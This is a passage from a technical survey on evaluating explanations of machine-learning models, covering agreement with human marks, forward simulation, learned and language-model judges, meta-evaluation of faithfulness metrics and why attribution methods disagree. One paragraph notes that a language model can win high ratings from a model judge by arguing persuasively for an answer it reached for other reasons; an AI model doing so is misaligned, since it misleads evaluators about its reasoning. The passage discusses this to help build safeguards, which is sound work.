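Human annotators also agree with each other less than a single reference suggests. *ERASER* measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and reports values between .62 and .85 for its datasets, including .74 for e-SNLI. In some datasets, including e-SNLI, these values overstate agreement because each person's marks are compared with a majority vote that includes those same marks.

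Agreement is lower for hate speech. Muscato and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure, of .49 for the marks in HateXplain and .62 for those in a Portuguese dataset. The average IoU between annotators in HateXplain was .35, below the .5 that an explanation needs to count as a match under IOU F1, so many annotators would fail this test against one another.

Some of the disagreement reflects different views of the post. In one example, two annotators labelled a post about immigration as hate speech and marked words such as "illegal" and "islamic". A third labelled it offensive and also marked "idiot". A majority vote drops "idiot" from the reference, so an explanation that includes it loses precision. Muscato and colleagues recommend keeping these differences by giving each word a score based on how many people marked it. This preserves reasonable minority views as well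 as careless marks, which can't be distinguished from the scores alone.

### Predicting the model from its explanation

Forward simulation measures usefulness more directly than overlap does. Jacovi and Goldberg describe it as giving people an input and its explanation, without access to the model, and asking them to predict the model's output. Predictions are scored against what the model actually did, so a strange but informative explanation can do well. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses forward simulation to compare attributions put into words with rationales that a model writes itself.

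The result depends on what people have to predict. Suppose they know that the toy classifier scores an empty review at .10, and they predict the full review's score by adding the attribution scores to that. They get the correct answer, .90, with Shapley values, but .15 with occlusion. If they have to predict what happens when "awful" is removed, they would correctly predict no change from occlusion, but a fall of .375 from Shapley values.

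People can often guess a model's output from the text alone, so a forward simulation test needs a second group that gets no explanation, as well as inputs that the model gets wrong. Even then, the test cannot establish faithfulness by itself, because an unfaithful explanation can also reveal the output, much as the highlighted punctuation marks in Jacovi and Goldberg's imagined system revealed the model's mistakes.

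### Learned and model-based judges

Researchers can train a model to predict how people would rate explanations, instead of comparing the explanations with fixed marks. Kazmierczak and colleagues built PASTA to do this, using 1,000 images, 20 explanation methods and about 633,000 ratings from 24 annotators. The annotators answered six questions, including whether an explanation matched how they would explain the predicted class, whether it was easy to understand and how much it changed when the image changed slightly.

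The automatic judge, the PASTA-score, lays the attribution over the image as a heat map, turns the result into a list of numbers with a pretrained vision-language model, and passes these numbers and the label to a small network trained to predict the rating. Explanations made of concepts (such as "has wings") are written as sentences and go through the same process, so their scores can be compared with those of heat maps. The test images and explanation methods did not appear in the training data.

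The best version had a weighted kappa of .47 with the most common human rating on the question about matching one's own explanation. A randomly chosen annotator had .85, although the most common rating again includes that annotator's own vote. On ease of understanding, the figures were .24 and .73. The score is therefore a rough guide for averages over many images and unreliable for a single explanation.

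Kazmierczak and colleagues also compared the PASTA-score with an earlier benchmark of human expectations and called the rankings consistent, but the comparison covered only three methods, too few to validate the score. Guided backpropagation came last in both rankings. RISE, which covers random parts of an image, ranked clearly above GradCAM in the benchmark but marginally below it on the PASTA-score (3.11 against 3.15).

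Like human marks, the judge has no access to the model being explained. Kazmierczak and colleagues showed what this can lead to by changing how RISE weights its masks:

weight = λ × PASTA-score + (1 − λ) × model's score for the class

With λ = 0 this is ordinary RISE. With λ = 1 the model no longer affects the weights, and the maps began to highlight invented regions and omit others. In another experiment, PASTA-scores for methods based on internal activations fell as the image models got larger. Kazmierczak and colleagues think this is probably because large models store information in background patches, which the maps then highlight. If so, the judge may be giving lower scores to maps that accurately show something odd about the model.

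A general-purpose language model can act as judge without any training on ratings, as GPT-4 in effect did for Lu and Ma. This takes little effort, but persuasive text can influence the judge. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) had language models write the best short case for or against an answer, whatever the answer's merits. These arguments changed how plausible both people and language models rated the answer. The risk is greatest for free-text explanations, where a model can get a high rating by arguing well for an answer it reached for other reasons. One safeguard is to include well-written explanations of answers known to be wrong and check whether the judge rates them highly.

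## Testing the faithfulness metrics themselves

Faithfulness metrics disagree about real models as well as the toy review. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) gives an example with four explanations of a film-review classifier's prediction for the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". The sufficiency metric ranked occlusion's explanation first and LIME's last. A metric that counts how many words one must remove before the predicted class changes ranked LIME's first and occlusion's last.

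Faithfulness metrics also disagree outside text classification. In *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (2023), Barr, Fatsi and colleagues compared three metrics on five tabular datasets and found little consensus. For free-text explanations, *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) reports that two metrics disagreed on an average of 48% of the cases in one dataset across four language models.

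Nobody can check a metric's accuracy directly when the right explanation is unknown, so most tests check something weaker, such as whether the metric gives consistent results or gives bad scores to obviously bad explanations.

### Reliability tests from psychometrics

Psychologists distinguish a test's validity (whether it measures what it should) from its reliability (whether its results are consistent). A test must be reliable to be valid, but reliability alone isn't enough. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, applied this idea to faithfulness metrics by checking whether a metric ranks explanation methods consistently across images.

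The experiment used one image network, the 10,000 test photographs of CIFAR-10, four explanation methods and an edge detector, which ignores the network. The main metric, AOPC, is the average fall in the network's score as up to 100 pixels are removed. It was calculated once with the most important pixels removed first, where a large fall indicates a good explanation, and once with the least important removed first, where a small fall does. Another metric correlates each pixel's importance with the fall in score when only that pixel is changed. Removed pixels were replaced with either the dataset's average colour or random colours.

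To measure whether the images agree on the ranking of methods, Tomsett and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

The highest alpha was .48, and researchers often regard anything below .65 as unreliable. The edge detector raised even that figure, because it ranked about the same on every image. Removing it lowered the same metric's alpha to .37, and also using random colours lowered it to .13.

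Alpha may be low because the metric is erratic, or because some methods really are more faithful on some images than on others, in which case even a perfect metric would rank them differently from image to image. Either way, a method's average score poorly predicts whether it will give the best explanation of the next image.

The metrics also disagreed. Across the images, the correlation between the single-pixel metric and AOPC with the most important pixels removed first was between 0 and .34, depending on the explanation method. The two versions of AOPC had correlations of .11 to .77. These positive correlations indicate disagreement, because a large fall in the score is good when the most important pixels are removed first and bad when the least important are. Some images probably lose their score easily whichever pixels are removed.

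The overall rankings reversed too. When removed pixels were replaced with the average colour, input times gradient ranked best if the most important pixels were removed first and worst if the least important were removed first. The edge detector was among the best in the second test. Tomsett and colleagues point out that it gives low importance to large areas of uniform colour, and replacing these with the average colour removes little information. A picture made without using the model can therefore score well on a faithfulness metric.

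These results come from a single network, so they show only that such metrics can be unreliable. Later researchers adopted alpha as a standard check, as in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) and *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024). *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) proposes making the rankings more consistent by changing how the network is trained, which doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing network.

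### Comparisons with random explanations

Chan and colleagues test whether a metric can recognise the better of two explanations. They call the probability that it does so diagnosticity. For a metric F and two explanations u and v of the same output,

diagnosticity = P( F scores u as more faithful than v | u is more faithful than v )

Testing a faithfulness metric requires pairs of explanations in which one is known to be more faithful. In this test, the less faithful explanation, v, gives every word a random score between 0 and 1. The other, u, comes from LIME, occlusion, saliency or integrated gradients, and is treated as more faithful because these methods at least use the model.

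In the toy review, Shapley values rank the words "awful", "dreadful", "slow", and a random ranking is equally likely to be any of the six possible orders. Averaged over the top one and top two words, comprehensiveness is higher for Shapley values than for four of the six orders and equal for the other two. If ties count as failures, the diagnosticity of comprehensiveness is 67%. Sufficiency is better for Shapley values than for two of the orders, equal for two and worse for two, so its diagnosticity is 33%. Sufficiency does worse because the order "awful", "slow", "dreadful" starts with the two words that preserve the full score of .90.

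Chan and colleagues used 8,000 pairs for each combination of three text datasets and two models. The table gives the averages over the datasets and the number of times each metric has to run the model.

| Metric | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, convolutional network | Runs of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity: correlation of word scores with the model's score as words return | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
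| Correlation of word scores with the effect of removing each word | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Share of words removed before the class changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Whether removing the top word changes the class | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

They recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which have high diagnosticity and take little computation. The last metric appears to do far worse than chance, but this is mostly because of ties. It can only be 0 or 1, and removing a single word seldom changes the predicted class, so in most pairs both members get the same score.

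The percentages rest on the assumption that real methods beat random scores. Chan and colleagues prove that if this holds with a probability above 1 − ε for every pair, the estimated diagnosticity is off by less than ε. They don't measure ε, but it may not be tiny, because three common methods did worse than random removal in Hooker's retraining experiments on photographs. If random scores beat the real method in a fifth of the pairs, a perfect metric would score only 80%.

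Distinguishing explanations from random scores is also an easy test for a metric. Someone choosing between LIME and integrated gradients has to compare two explanations that both contain information about the model. A metric may reliably distinguish each from random scores without being able to tell which is better.

Stassin and colleagues compared 14 metrics for image explanations and included three dummy maps that a faithfulness metric should rank badly: random noise, the output of an edge detector, and a spot in the centre of the image. They ran the comparison on ImageNet with two networks and on CIFAR-10 with one. None of the six faithfulness metrics consistently gave all three dummies a bad rank. With ResNet-50, pixel flipping ranked random noise well, and one monotonicity metric ranked the central spot best or worst depending on the dataset.

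Noise maps probably score well because removing scattered pixels from all over a photograph creates an off-distribution input. The result for the central spot is weaker evidence against the metric. Photographers usually put the subject in the middle, so the spot may cover pixels the network does use.

Stassin and colleagues also measured how similarly the metrics rank the nine real methods and the three dummies. No pair of faithfulness metrics had a statistically significant correlation in all three settings. By contrast, two metrics for the size of an explanation had a Kendall's τ of at least .94 in every setting, and maximum and average sensitivity had a τ of at least .88. With only twelve maps, a moderate correlation can easily fail to reach significance, so some of the faithfulness metrics may agree more than this result suggests. But they clearly agree less than the metrics for other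 properties do.

### Small and large disturbances

Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, test metrics without assuming that any explanation is better than another. Their procedure, MetaQuantus, disturbs the input or the model's weights, recomputes the explanations and scores them again with the metric. The results should stay much the same after a minor disturbance, which leaves the predicted class unchanged, but should change after a disruptive one, which alters the class.

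For images, the minor input noise is at most .001 per pixel and the disruptive noise ranges from 0 to 1. For the weights, MetaQuantus multiplies each one by a random number centred on 1, with a small or a large spread. It then computes four numbers between 0 and 1:

- the average p-value of a statistical test comparing the metric's scores before and after minor noise;
- 1 minus the same p-value for disruptive noise;
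- how often an explanation method keeps its rank after minor noise;
- how often an explanation's score gets worse after disruptive noise.

The metric's overall result is the average of the four. The table gives the results for two faithfulness metrics on ImageNet, averaged over noise in the input and in the weights. The last column is for an artificial metric that Hedström and colleagues built to check their own procedure, and it always returns the same scores.

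| | Faithfulness correlation | Pixel flipping | Constant metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores stable under minor noise | .51 | .52 | 1 |
| Scores change under disruptive noise | .57 | .85 | 0 |
| Ranks stable under minor noise | .34 | .71 | 1 |
| Scores worse after disruptive noise | .51 | .72 | 0 |
| Overall | .48 | .70 | .50 |

The third row is the most damaging for faithfulness correlation. The experiment compared three explanation methods, so a random ranking would leave each method in its old place a third of the time. After noise too faint to see was added, faithfulness correlation kept methods in their old places no more often than that. The noise may not be the only cause, because the metric draws random sets of pixels and can give a different ranking each time it runs.

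The overall number is harder to interpret and less useful than the separate rows it averages. The constant metric, which measures nothing, gets .50, slightly more than faithfulness correlation, though the gap is within the margin of error. The first row also has a practical ceiling. If minor noise moves the scores up and down without any trend, the p-values average about .5, so only a metric that barely reacts to anything can get close to 1.

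A more basic objection is that MetaQuantus's disruptive-noise test assumes that explanations of a disrupted model are worse, when they can be perfectly accurate. For example, in a linear model without a constant term, input times gradient gives each feature's exact contribution. Scrambling the weights changes the contributions, but the method still gives them exactly. A correct faithfulness metric should therefore give the highest score both times, but MetaQuantus would penalise it for not lowering its score. Hedström and colleagues themselves warn that a reliable metric is not necessarily valid.

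### A ranking known in advance

Barr and colleagues avoided this problem by making the explanations worse and leaving the model unchanged. They trained a logistic regression on synthetic data and took each feature's weight times its value as the true explanation. They then shuffled the explanations among a growing share of the rows, so that more rows had another row's explanation. A good metric's score should fall steadily as that share grows.

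Only one of Barr and colleagues' three metrics responded as it should when rows were shuffled. This metric alters the features in order of importance and tracks how much performance drops. The second metric, which draws on topology, compares the overall shape of a set of explanations with the shapes of sets from other methods. It hardly reacted until half the rows were shuffled. It also rewards resemblance to other methods rather than accuracy, so they note that it will probably select a poor method if most of the candidates are poor.

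The third metric, the prediction gap on important features (PGI), adds random noise to the k features that an explanation ranks highest and records the average size of the change in the output. PGI did not decline steadily, and it also depends heavily on k. On a spam-detection dataset, one version of integrated gradients came first for k up to 11, a second for k from 12 to 41, and a third for larger k.

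PGI may have failed the shuffling test because it gives higher scores to explanations that rank features by weight, while the test's true explanations rank them by contribution, which is weight times value. Suppose one feature has a weight of 2 and a value of .1, and another has a weight of 1 and a value of 3. Their contributions are .2 and 3, so the true explanation ranks the second feature first. But adding the same noise to either feature moves the model's raw score twice as far for the first, because the effect depends only on the weight. Shuffling the contributions among rows doesn't necessarily move them any further from the ranking by weight.

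### Three choices in every metric

Shanklin and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement between metrics is of this kind. They split a metric into three parts:

faithfulness = A over comparisons ω of [ ℓ(ω) ]

The comparisons ω are the altered inputs that the metric sets against the original, such as the review without its top two words. The assessment ℓ determines what counts in the explanation's favour at each comparison, for instance a large fall in the model's score. The aggregation A combines the assessments into one number, usually by averaging. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight existing metrics in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. (ROAR does not fit, because it retrains the model.) The eight fall into three groups:

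| Group | Claim that the metrics test | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | The scores predict or track changes in the output | Infidelity, faithfulness correlation |
| Dependence | Disturbing the selected features changes the output | Comprehensiveness, AOPC, PGI |
| Retained support | The selected features keep the output high, or disturbing the others leaves it unchanged | Sufficiency, insertion area, PGU (the counterpart of PGI for unimportant features) |

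Metrics within a group can differ. Comprehensiveness and AOPC use the same assessment but different comparisons. Comprehensiveness and PGI also differ in their assessment. For example, if disturbing the top features raises the model's score by 0.2, that counts against the explanation under comprehensiveness but in its favour under PGI.

A small model shows how far the groups can diverge. It has four features and gives a score of 20 when all are present. Removing features 1, 2, 3 and 4 one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Keeping only two features gives 1 for the pair {1, 2}, 7 for {2, 3}, 6 for {3, 4} and 5 for {1, 4}. Shanklin and colleagues compare three attributions, using the top two features for sufficiency and comprehensiveness:

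| Scores for features 1 to 4 | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution scores best on one metric. The first exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but its top two features alone produce almost none of the score.

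Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement. An explanation has to describe the model accurately, but a list of important words could mean either that the prediction depends on those words or that those words are enough to produce it. The intended use has to determine which claim matters, and therefore which metric to apply.

### Different claims or noisy measurements

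The rival view is that the metrics all measure the same quantity, each with some error. If so, researchers should look for the most accurate metric or average several of them.

Random error cannot explain all of the disagreement. Every value in the table for the four-feature model is exact because the model involves no sampling. Tomsett's two versions of AOPC ranked the methods in opposite orders even after averaging over 10,000 images, which would have removed most random error.

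But measurement error is clearly part of the problem. In Stassin's experiments, the choice between black and white replacement pixels could reorder the methods, though it doesn't matter to someone asking whether a model relies on the original pixels. The ranking by faithfulness correlation also changed after invisible noise was added, and nothing suggests that the claim being tested had changed. Shanklin and colleagues allow that some choices, including the baseline, can be either part of the claim or a source of error, depending on the setting. Their argument is conceptual, and they don't estimate how much of the disagreement in practice comes from each source.

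One can partly separate the two by reducing the error and seeing what disagreement remains. More samples reduce random error, and training a model on masked inputs reduces the error from strange inputs. When Hase and colleagues trained on masked inputs, the differences between ways of removing a word almost disappeared, so those differences were probably mostly error. No such improvement would remove the conflict between sufficiency and comprehensiveness in the toy review, because the model's score for every set of words is already known exactly.

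The account therefore seems right about conflicts between the groups, while the thermometer view fits many conflicts between versions of a single metric. It makes sense to average repeated runs of comprehensiveness, but averaging comprehensiveness with sufficiency combines measures of two different properties. Diagnosticity and MetaQuantus can also help users choose among versions of a metric, but higher diagnosticity is not a reason to use comprehensiveness when the user needs to know whether the selected features are sufficient.

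### Choosing a metric for credit denials

Shanklin and colleagues apply their account to a legal requirement. A US lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the "principal reasons", which must accurately describe the factors the lender scored. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for finding these reasons when a model is too complex to read. It groups related features into factors, computes each factor's Shapley value relative to an approved reference applicant, and names the factors with the largest values.

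Suppose an applicant has a short credit history and uses a large share of the available credit. Together these raise the model's log-odds of default by 4, but either one alone adds nothing. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, so history and credit use get 2 each, late payments get 3 and inquiries get 2.5. A notice with room for two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the history or the credit use alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either late payments or inquiries.

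Applying several measures to three possible notices gives three different winners:

| Factors named | Sum of Shapley values | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency (low is good) | Average fall from correcting one named factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments, inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4 | 2.75 |
| Late payments, credit use | 5 | 7 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| History, credit use | 4 | 4 | 5.5 | 4 |

All of these values are exact, so the choice of which notice to send has to depend on the notice's purpose, not on better measurement. If the purpose is to divide responsibility for the high score among the factors, the Shapley ranking is defensible. But under US law, these notices are also meant to help applicants correct errors and improve their chances. If the lender's record of the applicant's credit use is wrong and the score has to fall by 3.5 for approval, correcting that one entry would be enough, but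 a notice based on the Shapley ranking gives the applicant no reason to check it.

The notice should show where the application fell short, which is a reason to use a reference applicant who only just qualifies. One of the regulator's examples uses applicants at or slightly above the passing score, but the illustration in the bank's proposal uses a profile at the favourable 75th percentile on every predictor.

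It is still unclear how to treat interactions between factors. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone works in this example but fails if the model adds 4 when either the history or the credit use is bad. If both are bad, correcting only one changes nothing, like removing "awful" from the toy review, so the ranking gives both factors zero. Shanklin and colleagues offer no rule that covers both cases. They ask lenders and auditors to state and justify the choices built into a metric, so that others can challenge any that merely favour the lender's preferred explanation.

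## What agreement between methods shows

Since faithfulness metrics disagree, researchers have often judged explanation methods by comparing them with each other. They count it in a new method's favour if it ranks features much as established methods do, and suspect that it is wrong if it doesn't. The comparison is easy because it needs no human annotations and no altered inputs beyond those the methods already use, but neither agreement nor disagreement reliably shows whether the new method is right.

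### Attention weights and the correlation test

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, popularized this kind of test. They reasoned that if attention weights show which words matter, the weights should correlate with other measures of importance. Most of their models were bidirectional LSTMs, which read each text forwards and backwards. For each text, they ranked the words by attention weight, by gradient and by the change in output when a word is left out, then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ.

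The correlation between attention and gradients averaged about .35 on short film-review sentences, .44 on long reviews and −.02 on one synthetic reading task. Gradients and the effects of leaving words out correlated more strongly with each other than with attention, by .2 to .25 on average. Jain and Wallace concluded that standard attention weights should not be treated as explanations. They conceded that the other two measures are not ground truth and that how strong the correlation should be is subjective.

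In a second experiment, they searched for very different attention weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), a reply by Wiegreffe and Pinter, objects that this search treated each weight as independent of the parameters that compute it.

The correlation with gradients was much higher, between .50 and .79, when Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with a simpler encoder that processes each word separately. Part of this increase follows from the arithmetic. The model's output depends on the sum of αₜhₜ over the words, where αₜ is the attention weight of word t and hₜ is its representation. Jain and Wallace did not let the gradient pass through the calculation of the weights, so in the simple model

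gradient score of word t ∝ αₜ × | θ · ∂hₜ/∂xₜ |

where θ is the output layer's list of weights and xₜ is the word. The attention weight is a factor in the very score it is compared with. In an LSTM, each word also affects the representations of its neighbours, so its gradient score mixes the attention weights of many positions. The high correlation in the simple model is therefore poor evidence that two independent measures found the same words.

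### How much established methods agree

Other researchers soon treated higher correlation as an improvement. Mohankumar and colleagues (2020), for example, modified an LSTM so that its attention weights correlated better with integrated gradients. In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) asked whether established methods agree well enough to serve as a standard.

Researchers compared attention with LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and two approximations of Shapley values, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP. Grad-SHAP averages integrated gradients over several baselines, and Deep-SHAP does the same with DeepLIFT. They explained the predictions of a bidirectional LSTM and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on 500 test inputs from each of five text datasets.

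| | Mean Kendall's τ |
|---|---|
| Among the five methods, both models | .27 |
| Among the five methods, LSTM | .43 |
| Among the five methods, DistilBERT | .11 |
| Between attention and the five methods, both models | .17 |

These averages leave out comparisons between a method and its own Shapley variant. Ignoring ties, a τ of .27 means two methods put about 63% of word pairs in the same order, and a τ of .11 means about 55%. Random rankings would agree on 50%.

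Neely and colleagues reject agreement between methods as a test of whether an explanation is right. If the test were valid, at most one of the five methods could be close to the right ranking for DistilBERT. A ranking of words describes only a small part of a model's behaviour, so several different rankings can be equally faithful, as those from occlusion and Shapley values are in the toy review. Without a known right answer, they argue, a rank correlation measures only how similar two rankings are.

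Kendall's τ can also be low when two explanations look alike to a reader, because it gives every pair of words equal weight, including pairs that hardly matter. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) shows a film-review sentence for which almost every method highlights the word "technically", although the average correlation is only .01. Suppose two methods agree on the two most important words in a sentence of 20, in the same order, but rank the other 18 at random. Of the 190 pairs, the methods always agree on the order of the 37 that include a top word, while agreements and disagreements on the other 153 cancel out on average. The expected τ is 37/190, or .19, which is about as low as the averages above.

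Comparing only the top few words avoids this problem but requires choosing how many to compare. Neely and colleagues suggest instead that people check whether explanations match their intuition for the case at hand, alongside diagnostic tests such as those of Atanasova and colleagues. The intuition check measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

### What practitioners count as disagreement

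Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Twenty-four thought the scores were not comparable between methods. They looked instead at which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign, and at whether one feature, such as salary, ranked above another.

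Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Let Tₐ and T_b be the sets of the k features that explanations a and b rank highest. Then

feature agreement = |Tₐ ∩ T_b| / k

rank agreement = (features in both sets with the same rank in each) / k

sign agreement = (features in both sets with the same sign in each) / k

Signed rank agreement counts only features that match in both rank and sign. The last two measures cover a set of features chosen by the user. One is Spearman's rank correlation, and the other is

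pairwise rank agreement = (pairs that both explanations put in the same order) / (all pairs)

The study applied the measures to LIME, KernelSHAP (which estimates Shapley values by sampling) and four gradient methods. The data were records of criminal defendants (COMPAS), German credit applications, news texts and photographs.

Chance levels matter when reading the results. COMPAS has only seven features, so two random sets of five share .71 of their features on average and never less than .6. It was therefore to be expected that Krishna and colleagues found somewhat higher values on COMPAS for feature agreement than for most of the other measures. For the news texts they used k = 11, a quarter of the average length, so random rankings would have a feature agreement of about .25 and a rank agreement of about .02. Most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below .1, which is low but can still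 be well above chance.

On COMPAS, plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and input times gradient agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed. Disagreement for neural networks was similar to that for logistic regression or stronger. On photographs, agreement depended on what counted as a feature. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions, had a rank correlation of .90, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of .001.

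In a second study, 25 researchers and engineers saw pairs of explanations for a COMPAS network and said which they would rely on. When the explanations disagreed, participants chose KernelSHAP 67% of the time it was on offer and input times gradient 7%. They gave three main kinds of reason:

- the method had better theory or a more recent paper behind it (33%);
- the explanation matched their intuition (32%);
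- LIME and Shapley values suit tabular data (23%).

None of these reasons involves testing the explanation against the model. Of the fourteen participants who had encountered disagreements in their own work, seven resolved them with personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and only two proposed using a metric such as faithfulness. The sample is small, but it suggests that people often choose an explanation based on the method's reputation.

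### Why methods give different answers

Two attributions may explain different outputs of the same model. Suppose a classifier gives an applicant log-odds of 3 for default, which is a probability of .95. Feature A adds 2 to the log-odds and feature B subtracts 2.5. If occlusion explains the log-odds, B matters more. If it explains the probability, removing A lowers it by .22 and removing B raises it by .04, so A matters about five times as much.

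The baseline and the quantity being measured can also differ. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, consider these the main causes of disagreement. A linear model is enough to show both. Let the output be x₁ + x₂, let the features average 0 and 2 in the data, and take the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 2.5:

| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
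|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zeros | 1 | 2.5 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of averages | 1 | .5 |

The gradient measures sensitivity. The other two rows both measure contributions, but their different baselines put the features in opposite orders. Across many inputs, however, the scores of x₂ under the two baselines always differ by 2, so they correlate perfectly. Koenen and Wright found the same pattern in simulations with known effects. When they standardised the features, most methods that measure contributions gave scores that correlated closely with the true effects, and hence with each other, but rankings within a single input still differed.

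They also found that a method can be bad at one task and good at another. Gradients were close to useless for measuring a feature's contribution to a prediction. But when only 10 of 20 features affected the outcome linearly, gradients separated those 10 from the rest almost perfectly.

Koenen and Wright's simulations used only simple networks, with no correlated features or interactions, so baselines may explain less of the disagreement in other settings. Neely and colleagues' results suggest that they do. In their experiments, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT both used the padding token as the baseline. The τ between the two methods ranged from .25 to .87 across datasets for the LSTM, but only from .05 to .22 for DistilBERT. Something other than the baseline must therefore make them disagree on the transformer, possibly because DeepLIFT's rules handle the multiplications inside attention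 layers badly.

A fourth cause is the neighbourhood, the range of inputs over which an explanation is supposed to hold. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, describe many popular methods as ways to approximate the model f near an input x with a simple function g:

g = the function in a simple class that minimises the average of ℓ(f, g) over the neighbourhood Z of x

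The simple class is usually the linear functions. Methods that use it differ in the neighbourhood Z and the error measure ℓ. For f(x) = x² at x = 1, a tiny neighbourhood gives the gradient, 2, while the straight line from a baseline of 0 has a slope of 1. If x rises to 1.1, the output rises by 0.21. The gradient predicts 0.20 and the line predicts 0.10. If x falls to 0, the output falls by 1, as the line predicts, but the gradient predicts a fall of 2. Han and colleagues prove that no single method is best in every neighbourhood, so a user has to decide which changes to the input matter before choosing a method.

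Sarpong and Commey turn these causes into a check for anyone who finds that two methods disagree:

1. Confirm that both explain the same output and use the same features.
2. Compare their baselines and their definitions of an absent feature.
3. Run each with more samples or steps to measure its approximation error.
4. Report a real disagreement only if none of these accounts for the difference.

By this standard, many published disagreements, such as those between gradients and Shapley values, are comparisons of different quantities.

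### An impossibility result

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask what a user can learn about a model from an attribution alone. The user wants to know how the output changes when feature j moves by up to δ from its current value, with the other features fixed. There are two candidate behaviours, for example that the output rises with the feature or that it falls. The theorem covers every method with two properties:

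- **Completeness:** the scores sum to the output on the input minus the average output over the baseline.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values have both. The theorem also needs two conditions. The baseline must give some probability to values of feature j outside the range the user is asking about. And the set of possible models must be rich enough to include those that follow either candidate behaviour inside that range and consist of two linear pieces outside it, which holds for neural networks of reasonable size. Then, for any rule that decides between the two behaviours from the attribution,

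specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity is the probability of a correct decision for the hardest model with the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the same probability for the hardest model with the second. Tossing a coin gives ½ for each, which reaches the limit, so in the worst case the attribution is no better than guessing.

A model with one feature shows why. With an input of 1 and a baseline of 0, completeness alone fixes the score at f(1) − f(0):

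| Model | Score | Effect of raising x slightly |
|---|---|---|
| Equals x | 1 | Output rises |
| Rises from 0 to 1.2 at x = .8, then falls with a slope of −1 | 1 | Output falls |
| Rises from 0 to 1 at x = .8, then stays flat | 1 | None |
| Falls from 1 to .8 at x = .8, then equals x | 0 | Output rises |

The score depends on the difference between two distant points, but the user is asking about the slope at one of them. Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree exactly in every row, but their agreement doesn't help the user. The same is true in the general proof, where Bilodeau and colleagues take any candidate behaviour and any score, and construct a model with that behaviour for which every complete and linear method gives feature j that score.

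Their experiments tested whether this worst case matters in practice. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested the explanation methods on two tasks: telling whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and telling whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. They found the true answers by moving one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. Integrated gradients and Shapley values were close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on single pixels of images.

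The theorem leaves several things possible:

- If the model is known to be linear, most methods describe its behaviour correctly.
- For small enough changes, the plain gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature.
- Complete and linear methods may do better on a narrower set of models, since the limit applies to the hardest model in a rich set.
- A user can simply run the model on altered inputs. For ten features, about 20,000 runs detect an output change of more than 1% with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms, if the output never changes faster than the input.

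The theorem starts from methods that have completeness and linearity, and limits what anyone can infer from their scores. It also doesn't concern disagreement, although Sarpong and Commey describe it as showing that no method can have a small set of desirable properties at once, so that disagreement is unavoidable. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that scores for single features cannot describe even some very simple functions with one group of correlated features, whereas scores for groups of features can.

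### When agreement is evidence

Agreement between two methods is good evidence only if they measure the same thing and tend to make different mistakes. Suppose each of two methods finds the most important of ten features 60% of the time, and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. If their mistakes are independent, both are right 36% of the time and both pick the same wrong feature less than 2% of the time, so when they agree, they are right 95% of the time. If they still err independently but always pick the same conspicuous feature when wrong, they are right only 69% of the time when they agree. If one method is a copy of the other, they always agree and are right 60% of the time, the same as either method alone.

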